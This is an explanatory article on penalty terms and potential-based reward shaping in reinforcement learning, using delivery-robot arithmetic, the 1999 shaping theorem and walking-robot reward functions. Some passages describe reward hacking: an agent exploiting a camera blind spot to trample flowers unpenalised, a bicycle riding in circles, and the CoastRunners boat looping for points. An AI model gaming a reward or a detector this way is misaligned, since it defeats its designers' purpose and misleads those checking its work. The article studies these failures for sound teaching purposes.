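# Penalty terms in reward functions: how designers discourage unwanted behaviour and why the method is brittle

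## What a penalty term is and how designers choose its size

A penalty term is a part of a reward function that subtracts a number from an agent's score whenever a specified unwanted event or action occurs. Designers use penalty terms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The programs trained this way range from walking robots to language models. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the size of the penalty, because its effect depends on what else the agent can earn or lose.

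The agent is the program that learns. At each step it is in some state (for a delivery robot, its square on the map) and takes an action, such as moving one square north. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. After each action, the reward function gives the agent a number, the reward. Training changes the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over one episode, such as one delivery or one game. Many designers also discount rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. When outcomes depend on chance, training aims to raise the average, or expected, return.

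Training compares policies by their total reward, so a policy that incurs a penalty on step 5 and collects a larger reward on step 10 scores higher than a policy that gets neither.

Designers usually write the reward for a step as a weighted sum:

R = R_task − Σ wᵢcᵢ

R_task is the reward for the job itself. Each cᵢ measures one unwanted thing, and each wᵢ is a penalty weight, which sets the size of that penalty relative to the other rewards. A cᵢ can be a yes-or-no value (1 if the robot is on a flower bed, otherwise 0) or a quantity. Either way it needs a detector, the rule, program or model that determines whether the event has occurred. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a robotics paper, states the form with a single term, task reward minus λ times a quantity such as the power in the robot's joints. It describes terms that discourage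 wasted power and abrupt movement as "almost universally implemented as penalties". Its own method gives a bounded bonus for low power use instead, because training scales down a step's whole reward when the robot breaks a limit, which would shrink the penalties too.

The weights in a reward function determine how much of one outcome offsets another. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the computer scientist Brad Knox reproduces a reward function that Min and colleagues published in 2019 for a driving agent. It gives between 0 and 1 for speed, adds 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle, and subtracts 0.25 for a lane change and 10 for a collision. One collision therefore subtracts as much as forty lane changes, and twenty overtakings offset it. Only the ratios between these numbers matter, so multiplying all of them by ten leaves the best policies unchanged,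 while multiplying only the penalties may change them.

### A delivery robot and a flower bed

Suppose a delivery robot earns +20 for reaching its goal and −1 for each step. The short route takes 10 steps and crosses two squares of flower bed, and the designer subtracts p for each of those squares. The robot can also stay at home and earn 0. Without discounting, the short route returns 20 − 10 − 2p = 10 − 2p. The effect of a given p then depends on the map.

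If a path around the bed takes 16 steps, it returns 20 − 16 = 4 for any p, while the path through the bed returns 10 − 2p. The robot goes around only if 4 is greater than 10 − 2p, which means p must be greater than 3. Above that value, the robot loses more points for crossing the two flower squares than the 6 it would lose for the extra steps. A p of 2 is too small, because the robot loses 4 points for trampling the flowers and still finishes with 6, more than it would get by going around.

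Now suppose there is no way around the flowers. The robot still delivers if p is below 5, but above 5 it stays at home because a delivery would earn a negative total reward. A p of 6 is too strong only if the designer would rather have the parcel delivered than save two squares of flowers.

On a map where the way round takes 26 steps, that path returns 20 − 26 = −6, which is worse than staying at home whatever the value of p. So no value of p makes the robot go round. It crosses the bed when p is below 5 and stays at home when p is above 5.

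| Penalty p per square | Return for crossing the bed | Best choice, 16-step detour | Best choice, no detour | Best choice, 26-step detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | cross | cross | cross |
| 4 | 2 | detour (returns 4) | cross | cross |
| 6 | −2 | detour (returns 4) | stay home (returns 0) | stay home (returns 0) |

A designer who wants both the parcel and the flowers on the 26-step map has to change something besides p. Raising the goal reward to 30 brings the return to 4 for the long way round and 20 − 2p for the short route, so the robot goes round if p is above 8. If the goal reward rises to 30 but p stays at 6, the short route returns 8, and the robot, which had been staying at home, goes back to driving through the flowers. Penalising idle time also works. If the robot loses 1 point for every step it spends at home, in episodes of 50 steps, staying there returns −50, and the long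 way round, at −6, is again the best choice once p passes 8.

The example leaves out chance, which limits how large p can be even where a good detour exists. On the 16-step map, any p above 3 works, even a million, because the detour never touches the bed. But if the robot skids onto one bed square on one detour in ten, the detour's expected return becomes 4 − 0.1p. That is negative when p is above 40, so the robot stops delivering.

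Discounting can eliminate the working range of p. With γ at 0.9, a fairly steep discount, the goal reward is worth about 4.1 by the sixteenth step, while the step costs add up to about 8.1. The same detour now returns roughly −4, so no value of p makes the robot take it.

Staying at home is an example of inaction, in which the agent avoids penalties by doing nothing useful. Training has still worked correctly when this happens, because 0 is the highest return available. The extreme case is a reward function that contains only penalties. Without the +20, the robot stays at home at every p, including 0. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on penalties that a program can verify, calls this the "inaction trap" and reports that training on a penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run.

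Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Suppose the detector is a camera above the flower bed, and one corner is outside its view. A 10-step route through that corner flattens two squares of flowers and still earns the full reward of 10. Raising the penalty p to 100 doesn't change this, because p multiplies the number of flattened squares the camera detects, which is zero.

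### Saying what is bad, and guiding the learner

The flower-bed penalty reflects something the designer cares about, and its size reflects how much. It belongs to the true reward, which measures what the designer wants before anyone adds anything to guide learning. In a simple example from Knox's lecture, an agent on a grid gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal. The return is the negative of the travel time, so raising the return means shortening the trip.

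Other penalties help the agent learn. A robot that begins with random moves may wander for a long time before it first reaches the +20, and until then it has little to learn from. So the designer adds hints, such as a small penalty for every step away from the goal, even though those steps aren't objectionable in themselves. A reward or penalty added to help the agent learn is called a shaping reward.

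The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In 1943, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by rewarding, by hand, movements that came closer and closer to the stroke they wanted. Skinner first used the word in print in his 1951 article "How to Teach Animals", as Peterson recounts in *The World's First Look at Shaping*.

Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, applies the idea to machines, using the example of a dog that learns to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. In the slides' notation, the agent trains on R′ = R + F, where R is the original reward and F the shaping reward. Parr doubts that constantly adjusting the rewards, as a pet owner does, is practical with robots. An animal trainer stops rewarding the early approximations as the animal improves,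 but if F stays in the sum until the end of training, it helps determine the final policy.

In the delivery robot example, each move on the grid takes the robot one square nearer to the goal or one square further away, so the 10-step route has no steps away from the goal and the 16-step detour has exactly three. A shaping penalty of 1 for each step away lowers the detour's return from 4 to 1, so the robot takes the detour only if p is above 4.5, instead of above 3. With a shaping penalty of 2, the detour returns −2 and the robot never takes it, whatever p is. The designer has then ruled out the wanted behaviour with a hint that was only supposed to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards leave the set of best policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. A penalty on every step away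 from the goal, with no matching bonus for the steps back towards it, does not have this property.

Knox's rule is "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and Knox recommends writing the true reward first and adding any shaping reward as a separate function. The designer can then plot the return with and without shaping during training. If the return with shaping climbs while the true return stays flat, the agent is earning more shaping reward without getting better at the task. Knox adds that in practice most reinforcement-learning problems have only one reward function, with the shaping already mixed in. Someone who finds a −2 in that function cannot tell whether it represents a harm or was added to guide learning, and so does not know whether it is safe to delete.

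### Settling on a weight

In principle, a designer could set p by asking how many steps of delay one square of flowers is worth. If the answer is 4, then p is 4. If the robot then crosses the bed on the 26-step map, it is following the designer's own trade-off, because the two squares it tramples are worth 8 steps of delay and the way round takes 16 extra steps. Some people find it easier to name a limit, such as one trampled square per hundred deliveries, than a trade-off, and that limit can be a constraint kept outside the reward.

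Designers usually follow a less principled procedure, trial and error. As Knox describes it, they write down a candidate reward function, pick a learning algorithm, train a policy, and, if the policy looks wrong, change the reward function and repeat. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error, as had all eight teams that described their process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021).

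*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports a user study in which eleven practitioners did a version of this work. They chose reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. An expert had already marked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips. The participants set the weights, watched the clips again and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied.

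The loop can work for the delivery robot. The designer starts with p at 1 and doubles it each time the robot flattens flowers. On the map where the detour takes 16 steps, the robot goes around the flowers once p reaches 4, so the designer stops there. But the designer has only tested that value on one map. On a map where the detour takes 19 steps, the detour returns 1 and the short route at p = 4 returns 2, so the robot goes through the flowers again.

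On the 26-step map, adjusting the penalty does not fix the robot's behaviour, because the fault is in the goal reward. The robot crosses the bed at a penalty of 4 and stays at home at 8, which strongly suggests to the designer that a value in between will work. The designer tries 6, then 5, then 4.5, and sees one bad behaviour or the other each time, but cannot tell from what the robot does that the goal reward is at fault.

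Booth and colleagues observed that experts tend to treat a reward as a rating of how good a single action is in a given state, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over the episode. This makes the problem harder to notice, because −6 for a flower bed, −1 for a step and +20 for a delivery seem proportionate when judged individually, and the problem appears only when they are added up.

Weights do not always need precise tuning. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested many combinations of weights on simulated human arms, with rewards based on the distance to a target, the effort spent and a bonus for success. The arm failed at its task when the effort weight was too large, but otherwise a fairly wide range of combinations worked. In runs with no effort term, varying the distance weight over three orders of magnitude made hardly any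 difference.

That fits the flower-bed arithmetic, in which any penalty above 3 works on the 16-step map and no penalty works on the 26-step one. The maps differ in whether the wanted behaviour, carried out without incurring any penalty, earns a higher return than doing nothing. In a problem this small, a designer can check that by hand before training. For a walking robot or a language model, the return of the wanted behaviour is much harder to work out in advance, and designers mostly learn it by training.

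## A bicycle that rode in circles, and the 1999 theorem on safe shaping

A reward that a designer adds only as a hint can make the wrong behaviour the best one. In the standard example, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected the reward during the half of each lap when it approached the goal and lost nothing during the other half.

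A simplified version gives the arithmetic. Suppose each step costs 1 point, reaching the goal pays 100, and the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, with no discounting. A lap with n steps towards the goal and n steps away returns

n(3 − 1) + n(0 − 1) = n

A ten-step lap therefore earns 5 points, and 21 laps earn more than the 100 points at the goal. The agent can circle for ever, so no policy that ends at the goal can earn as much. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every step away from the goal, a lap with n steps towards the goal and n steps away earns n(3 − 1) + n(−3 − 1) = −2n points, the same as it would without shaping.

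Discounting limits the total reward from circling, but circling may still be the better choice. The shortest loop, one step towards the goal and one step back, earns +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, repeating this forever is worth about 51 points, so heading for a nearby goal is still better. With γ at 0.999, it is worth about 501, and the agent circles.

Robot builders had used shaping for some years by then. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, mention a robot that Gullapalli and Barto trained to press keys in 1992. In 1994, Dorigo and Colombetti shaped a robot towards a predefined animal-like behaviour, and Mataric gave intermediate rewards to a group of mobile robots learning to forage. The bicycle's reward function had no penalty for going the wrong way, though shaping in animal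 training already included one. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an animal learning to use a feeding lever, which would be rewarded for moving closer and penalised for moving away or doing nothing.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues worked out how large the penalty for going back has to be. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it receives the shaping reward

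F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, this is the change in potential. In the loop above, the potential rises by 3 with each step nearer to the goal, so a step towards the goal adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3. The theorem guarantees that adding an F of this form leaves the set of best policies unchanged, even if the potential is badly chosen, subject to a condition on how episodes end, discussed below.

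Adding up the shaping rewards along a path shows why. Every potential between the first state and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so the two cancel. After T steps, the total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and potentials that stay within fixed bounds, the first part shrinks to zero. What remains is −Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the agent starts. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another depends on the two end points and not on the route. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent's environment, made up of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor.)

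The proof by Ng and colleagues works with the value of actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward and the best that can follow it:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

E stands for the average over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. Since Φ(s′) does not depend on a′, it can move inside the maximum:

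Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

Write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the problem with shaping, so Q̂ gives the best achievable returns in that problem. In each state, Q̂ differs from Q* by Φ(s), which is the same for every action. The action with the highest Q* therefore also has the highest Q̂, so the best policies are the same in both problems.

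Shaping lowers the return of every policy from a given state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so a policy within 2 points of the best with shaping is also within 2 points of the best without it. This matters in practice because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy.

### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, but some help the learner more than others. Ng and colleagues suggested choosing Φ to approximate V*(s), the highest expected return available from state s. If Φ equals V*, the best return in the shaped problem is zero from every state, which makes learning easy.

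They tried this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1 point, and there was no discounting. An attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal should thus advance by about 0.8 squares per step, so they estimated V* as

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal in squares) / 0.8

With this potential, the shaping reward adds 1.25 points for a move one square closer to the goal and subtracts 1.25 for a move one square away. An agent heading for the goal gets 0.8 squares closer per step on average, so its shaping reward averages 1 point per step, which cancels the step penalty. Its total reward is therefore about zero per step, and an agent that wanders gets less.

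The researchers compared unshaped learning with learning under Φ₀ and under half of Φ₀. In a harder version of the grid, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. There the potential was

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) · t

where n is the number of subgoals already reached and t is an estimate of the steps needed to go directly to the goal. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. A more finely tuned potential served as a comparison. The experiments supported the use of rough estimates like these as shaping potentials. That is fortunate, because a designer who knew V* exactly would already have solved the problem.

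The agent cannot earn the 8 points for a flag twice, because the state records which flags it has picked up. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, however, targets reappear after a boat hits them. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on the game's score. This agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

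*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the best policy. The boat's loop resembles the bicycle's, but this explanation assumes that the points distorted an underlying true reward, and CoastRunners gives no direct reward for progress around the course. If OpenAI had converted the target points into changes of potential, circling would have earned nothing extra, and neither would finishing the race. Every policy would have been equally good, so potential-based shaping could have helped only if there had also been a reward for finishing.

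### What "necessary" means in the theorem

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping is sure to be safe without further assumptions about the environment. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated machine learning, restates the result formally: if no Φ produces a given F, then for some transition probabilities and some reward function R, no policy that is best with F is also best without it.

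For example, suppose F subtracts 2 points for action a and nothing for action b, and both actions lead from s to the same state s′. Suppose also that R gives 1 point more for a than for b. The agent then does better with a by 1 point without F, but with b by 1 point once F is added. This works for a penalty of any size, since R can always favour a by half the penalty.

The converse means that a designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot rule out harm from other kinds of shaping, although they are not always harmful. Designers usually know something about the environment. They may know that the robot moves on a grid and cannot jump across it, but not where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues showed that such partial knowledge often makes no difference. Potential-based shaping with a bounded potential remains the only safe kind as long as the designer cannot rule out that the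 agent's actions let it choose which of the possible next states it reaches.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which other reward changes are safe if the designer knows the environment completely. The designer may make any change that keeps the best actions in each state exactly tied for best and all other actions worse. For example, the designer may penalise an action that no best policy takes.

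The delivery robot from the previous section has a true penalty of 4 for each square of flower bed it crosses. On the map with the 16-step detour, the best policy already goes around the bed, so an extra penalty of 10 per square doesn't change it. On the map without a detour, the best policy crosses the bed and earns a return of 2. The extra penalty lowers that return to −18, so the robot stays at home. The designer can add the extra penalty safely only after working out what the robot should do on every map it will use.

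### Why a real penalty falls outside the guarantee

Suppose the delivery robot can open a gate by pressing a button or by ramming it, and either action leaves the robot in the same place with the gate open. The designer wants to subtract 5 points for ramming. No potential can do this, because F depends only on the states before and after the action, and those are the same in both cases.

A designer who wants to penalise a place could try giving it a low potential. Suppose each square of the flower bed has a potential of −3 and every other square has a potential of 0. Without discounting, the robot loses 3 points when it drives onto the bed, loses nothing when it moves to the second flower square, and gains 3 when it leaves, so the penalty cancels out.

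The penalty still cancels out when future rewards are discounted. With γ at 0.9, the three shaping rewards are −2.7, +0.3 and +3. Discounted to the moment of entry, they are −2.7, +0.27 and +2.43, which add up to zero. A robot that parks on the flowers permanently receives 0.3 points for each step it stays there, and over time those rewards make up for the 2.7 it lost on the way in.

The parked robot also contradicts the common claim that the theorem guarantees loops earn nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that single steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards. The theorem guarantees that shaping gives looping no advantage over any other policy from the same starting state.

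So the theorem cannot make a penalty safe if it is meant to change the best policy. Designers subtract points for trampled flowers because the best policy would otherwise trample them, and a term that left the best policies unchanged would not prevent this. The flower-bed penalty therefore has to be part of the true reward R. The theorem takes R as given, so it doesn't help designers decide how large the penalty should be.

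The theorem does help with penalties that are only hints. In the previous section, a shaping penalty of 1 for each step away from the goal meant that p had to exceed 4.5, rather than 3, before the robot would take the 16-step detour. The designer can fix this by also adding a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal. The 10-step route then gains 10 points, and the detour gains 13 and loses 3, for the same total of 10. The robot again takes the detour whenever p is above 3.

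This repair does not cover the robot that stays at home, which gains no shaping reward. The table gives the returns for p = 6 on the map where the way round takes 26 steps.

| Policy | True return | With shaping | With shaping and a zero potential at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the flower bed | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| Take the 26-step way round | −6 | 4 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Staying at home is the best policy under the true reward, but with shaping the robot drives through the flowers. This happens because the total shaping reward depends on the potential of the final state, and the policies end in different places. The potential here is minus the distance to the goal, so it is −10 at home and 0 at the goal. Counting the potential as zero in whatever state ends the episode fixes the problem. The robot at home then receives 10 points on its last step, and all three policies gain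 the same shaping reward.

Bahrpeyma credits Grześ with showing in 2017 that breaking this rule changes the solution training reaches. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that the rule covers training episodes cut short by a time limit, which is easy to overlook because nothing special happens in the environment when the limit is reached.

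The rule also removes the last case in which a potential could act as a lasting penalty. If a crash ends the episode and the designer leaves the crash state's potential at −50, the agent never gets those points back, so the −50 is a real penalty and can change the best policy.

### A potential works like a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains simply what potential-based shaping does to a learner. The proof concerns Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimated returns Q(s, a). After each step, it moves the entry for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state.

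Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but each entry in its table starts out higher by Φ(s). Let Q₀ be the shaped learner's starting table, and let Δ be the change that training has made to an entry so far. If both learners go through the same experiences, both correct the entry for (s, a) in proportion to the same error:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′) ) − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

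The two Φ terms come from the shaping reward for the shaped learner and from the starting table values for the other. Both learners begin with Δ at zero, so they make the same first correction, which leads to the same second one, and so on throughout training. Their tables therefore continue to differ only by the starting offset, which is the same for every action in a state. Most learners choose actions by comparing the values within a state, so the two behave identically.

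Giving the flower bed a low potential is thus equivalent to giving the agent a low initial estimate of its value, which the agent corrects as it gains experience. For environments with a limited number of separate states, Wiewiora recommended setting the starting values directly and leaving the rewards unchanged.

The equivalence also means that a potential that is too low in the wrong places can slow learning badly, even though the best policy stays the same. When the agent has to find a goal, starting values below the true ones can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, while optimistic starting values keep it polynomial, at least where actions have predictable results. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for learners that use neural networks instead of tables.

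### Advice about actions

Lu and colleagues extended the 1999 result to games with several players, proving that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the result still holds if the potential changes during training, provided that each step uses the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrives.

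Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan published an extension in 2003 that seems to make room for penalties on actions. It lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next. The designer can now attempt the fine that was impossible before, by giving ramming the gate a potential of −5 and pressing the button a potential of 0. But the learned values are now Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the estimate for ramming is 5 points too high. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains that the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions. This cancels the −5 and leaves ramming exactly as attractive as it was without the advice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) also makes its guarantee conditional on removing such potentials from the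 final values.

People find it hard to express advice as a potential, so in 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that accepts any reward for any action as advice, for example +1 for moving right or down. While the agent learns its task, it also learns a potential from the advice with the sign reversed. Once that potential has settled, the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice. The researchers argued that if the potential starts at zero, the agent has nothing to add back, and the best policy stays the same. If they were right, a designer could safely use any penalty as advice.

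Behboudian and colleagues found the error. The agent has to add back the current potential, which stops being zero once the agent starts learning it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the remaining guarantee as covering only the first action of an episode.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid, where the agent got +1 for reaching the goal and an adviser gave +1 for each move away from it. The agent using the 2015 method did not settle on the shortest route, even when the experimenters made it explore more. The problem had not appeared in the original tests because they used only helpful advice.

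Adding back the current potential fixed the fault, and the agent then found the shortest route despite the bad advice. With good advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential grows more negative during training, so the agent adds back more than the amount that shaped its earlier rewards, and the difference counts against the moves the adviser recommended.

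Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping. It leaves the reward function unchanged and uses the advice only to influence the agent's choice of actions, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training. The agent found the best route on the small grid with both good and bad advice. With good advice, it also learned faster than an unadvised agent on a 20-by-20 grid and in cart-pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart.

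The best rate of decay depended on the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the weight fell to zero over 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A designer who does not know how good the advice is has to guess the rate. A penalty added this way has no influence by the end of training, so it cannot forbid anything.

### Adding a constant to the potential

Müller and Kudenko found that adding the same number to every potential can determine whether an agent learns within the available time, although in theory it changes nothing of importance. If the designer adds b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except those that end an episode, the shaping reward for every ordinary step changes by b. That change matters because an agent repeats an action when the result exceeds its starting estimate and avoids the action when the result falls short.

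The starting estimates matter even with a perfect potential. On a grid of 25 by 25 squares, Müller and Kudenko set Φ equal to V*, so the best action in each state earned a shaped reward of zero and every other action earned less. Agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. An agent that started at 0 learned it fast but took much longer to become steady, because untried actions had the same estimated value as the best ones. Changing the starting value by 0.01 solved this.

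In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces the value estimates, so a designer cannot easily choose their starting values. Adding a constant, b, to the potential has a similar effect to choosing them. On a grid where only the goal gave a reward, the agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when b matched their starting estimates.

On a grid where every step lost the agent 1 point, the matching shift again caused a problem with how episodes end. With γ at 0.95 and estimates starting at 0, b is 1 and every ordinary potential drops by 20, so ending an episode anywhere gives 20 points more than before. Some runs learned very quickly, while others got stuck returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an episode. Reaching the goal was still the best policy, as the theorem guarantees, but the stuck agents did not learn it in the time they had.

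Discounting can also make an agent lose points for progress. With γ at 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 50 to 50.4 earns 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. The shaping rewards still add up correctly over the whole path, but the single step misleads a learner that is just starting out. Müller and Kudenko reduced the problem by using potentials that grow exponentially, so that small improvements count for more.

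A good potential takes some work to construct, and many designers do without one. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successes in robotics relied on direct shaping rewards, which lack the theorem's guarantee. Reward functions for self-driving cars often contain such terms too.

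## Walking robots: many small penalties and the policy of standing still

Legged robots usually learn to walk with a reward function that has one or two rewards for moving as commanded and many small penalties for moving badly. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues published a typical example for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained 4,096 simulated robots in parallel in under 20 minutes. The weights in the table are in points per second.

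| Term | What it measures | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | closeness to the commanded speed, from 0 to 1 | +1 | the task |
| Turning | closeness to the commanded turning rate, from 0 to 1 | +0.5 | the task |
| Vertical speed | its square | −4 | no bouncing |
| Roll and pitch rates | their squares | −0.05 | a steady trunk |
| Joint motion | squared speeds and accelerations | −0.001 | smooth movement |
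| Torque | its square, over all joints | −0.00002 | less effort |
| Jerky commands | squared rate of change of the joint targets | −0.25 | smooth movement |
| Collisions | number of knee, shank and similar contacts | −0.001 | clean steps |
| Time in the air | seconds per step minus 0.5, for each foot | +2 | longer steps |

Each of the two task terms equals exp(−error²/0.25), which is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the error grows. A robot that stands still gets only 0.02 points a second for speed when told to walk at 1 metre per second, but 0.37 when told to walk at half that speed.

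The weights are hard to compare directly because they multiply quantities in different units. The torque weight is only 0.00002, but if each of the robot's 12 joints exerts 40 newton-metres, the penalty is 12 × 40² × 0.00002, or about 0.4 points a second. If the trunk moves up or down at 0.5 metres per second, the penalty is one point a second, equal to the reward for perfect speed. The penalty for a knee in constant contact with the ground is only 0.001 points a second.

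ANYmal has to turn on command, so its reward function penalises only unwanted rotation. Blum and Yoshida (2020), in *PPMC RL Training Algorithm*, penalised turning itself for a four-wheeled lunar rover:

R = 12.5 V − turning/18 − reversing/100 − torque/500 + alive/40

V is the rover's speed towards its next waypoint, and the last term is a bonus for not having failed yet. Blum and Yoshida say that finding a good combination of terms and weights is probably the most time-consuming part of setting up training.

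### What the penalties achieve

The ANYmal reward function does not specify a gait, yet the robots always learned to trot. Many leg movements produce the commanded speed, and the penalties favour the smoother and less strenuous ones. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) cites earlier work as showing that rewards based on saving energy can lead to stable, natural gaits. Its own reward function does not specify a gait either, but it penalises the robot for mechanical work in its joints and for bumping its thighs or calves, which would otherwise graze the edges of stairs.

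These penalties work well because the robot can save energy and still do its task, much as the delivery robot could spare the flowers by taking the 16-step detour.

Rudin and colleagues still had to tune the reward weights. Until they did, the simulated robot often dragged a leg or held its body at an odd height, and they put a policy on the physical robot only after tuning. They reduced the torque penalties for the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, and had to add a reward for standing on one foot before the two-legged Cassie would walk.

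### Standing still

The penalties can also stop a robot from learning to walk. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that an agent may ignore the reward for speed and learn to stand still because standing still keeps several penalties low.

Suppose a beginner's clumsy gait earns 0.3 points a second for speed and loses 0.8 in penalties, for a total of −0.5. Standing still scores 0. A practised gait would earn 1 and lose 0.4, for a total of 0.6. Walking well is the best policy, but training improves the policy in small steps. It can take the robot from −0.5 to 0 and leave it there, because the robot would have to return to clumsy gaits that score below 0 before it could reach 0.6. Unlike the delivery robot, which stayed at home because no other policy had a higher return, this robot can end up standing still even though a better policy exists.

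Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, produced this failure deliberately with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to press a button set in a box, and it lost points for hitting the rest of the box. Its reward on each step was

r = 0.001 × closeness + 2.5 × (depth of press) − 0.2 × tanh(force/20)

where the tanh function keeps the collision penalty below 0.2 however hard the arm hits the box. If the depth is in metres and the button moves 2 centimetres, a full press pays 0.05 a step. A knock against the box with a force of about 5 newtons cancels that.

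The researchers then raised the collision penalty sharply and trained sets of five policies with Domino, an existing method that looks for several different ways to do a task. These policies never touched the object, and their returns were close to zero. The researchers' own method first searches over whole smooth movements, without a learned policy, and then uses the best ones as training data. With the same raised penalties, its returns also fell, but all its policies pressed the button. Pressing the button therefore still gave higher returns than avoiding it, but Domino had not found policies that did so. In the same task with the normal penalty, another method, which explores by adding random noise to the policy's parameters, also produced so many collisions that its final policies tended to leave the button alone.

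A common repair is to raise the penalties gradually. The Solo12 researchers trained their robot on

r = r_speed − k × r_penalties

with k rising slowly from 0 to 1. In the example above, the clumsy gait scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 when k is 0.25, so it already beats standing still. By the time k reaches 1, the robot has learned to walk and can refine its gait.

Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, raised all penalties from zero in this way for a large collection of computer-generated robots. They report that this made training less sensitive to the exact weights, though they still adjusted four weights to improve the humanoids' gait. *GeCCo* (2025) ties the increase to the robot's progress instead of to time. Its penalties start at zero and grow with a difficulty level, which goes up when the robot completes at least 10 stages of its task in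 an episode.

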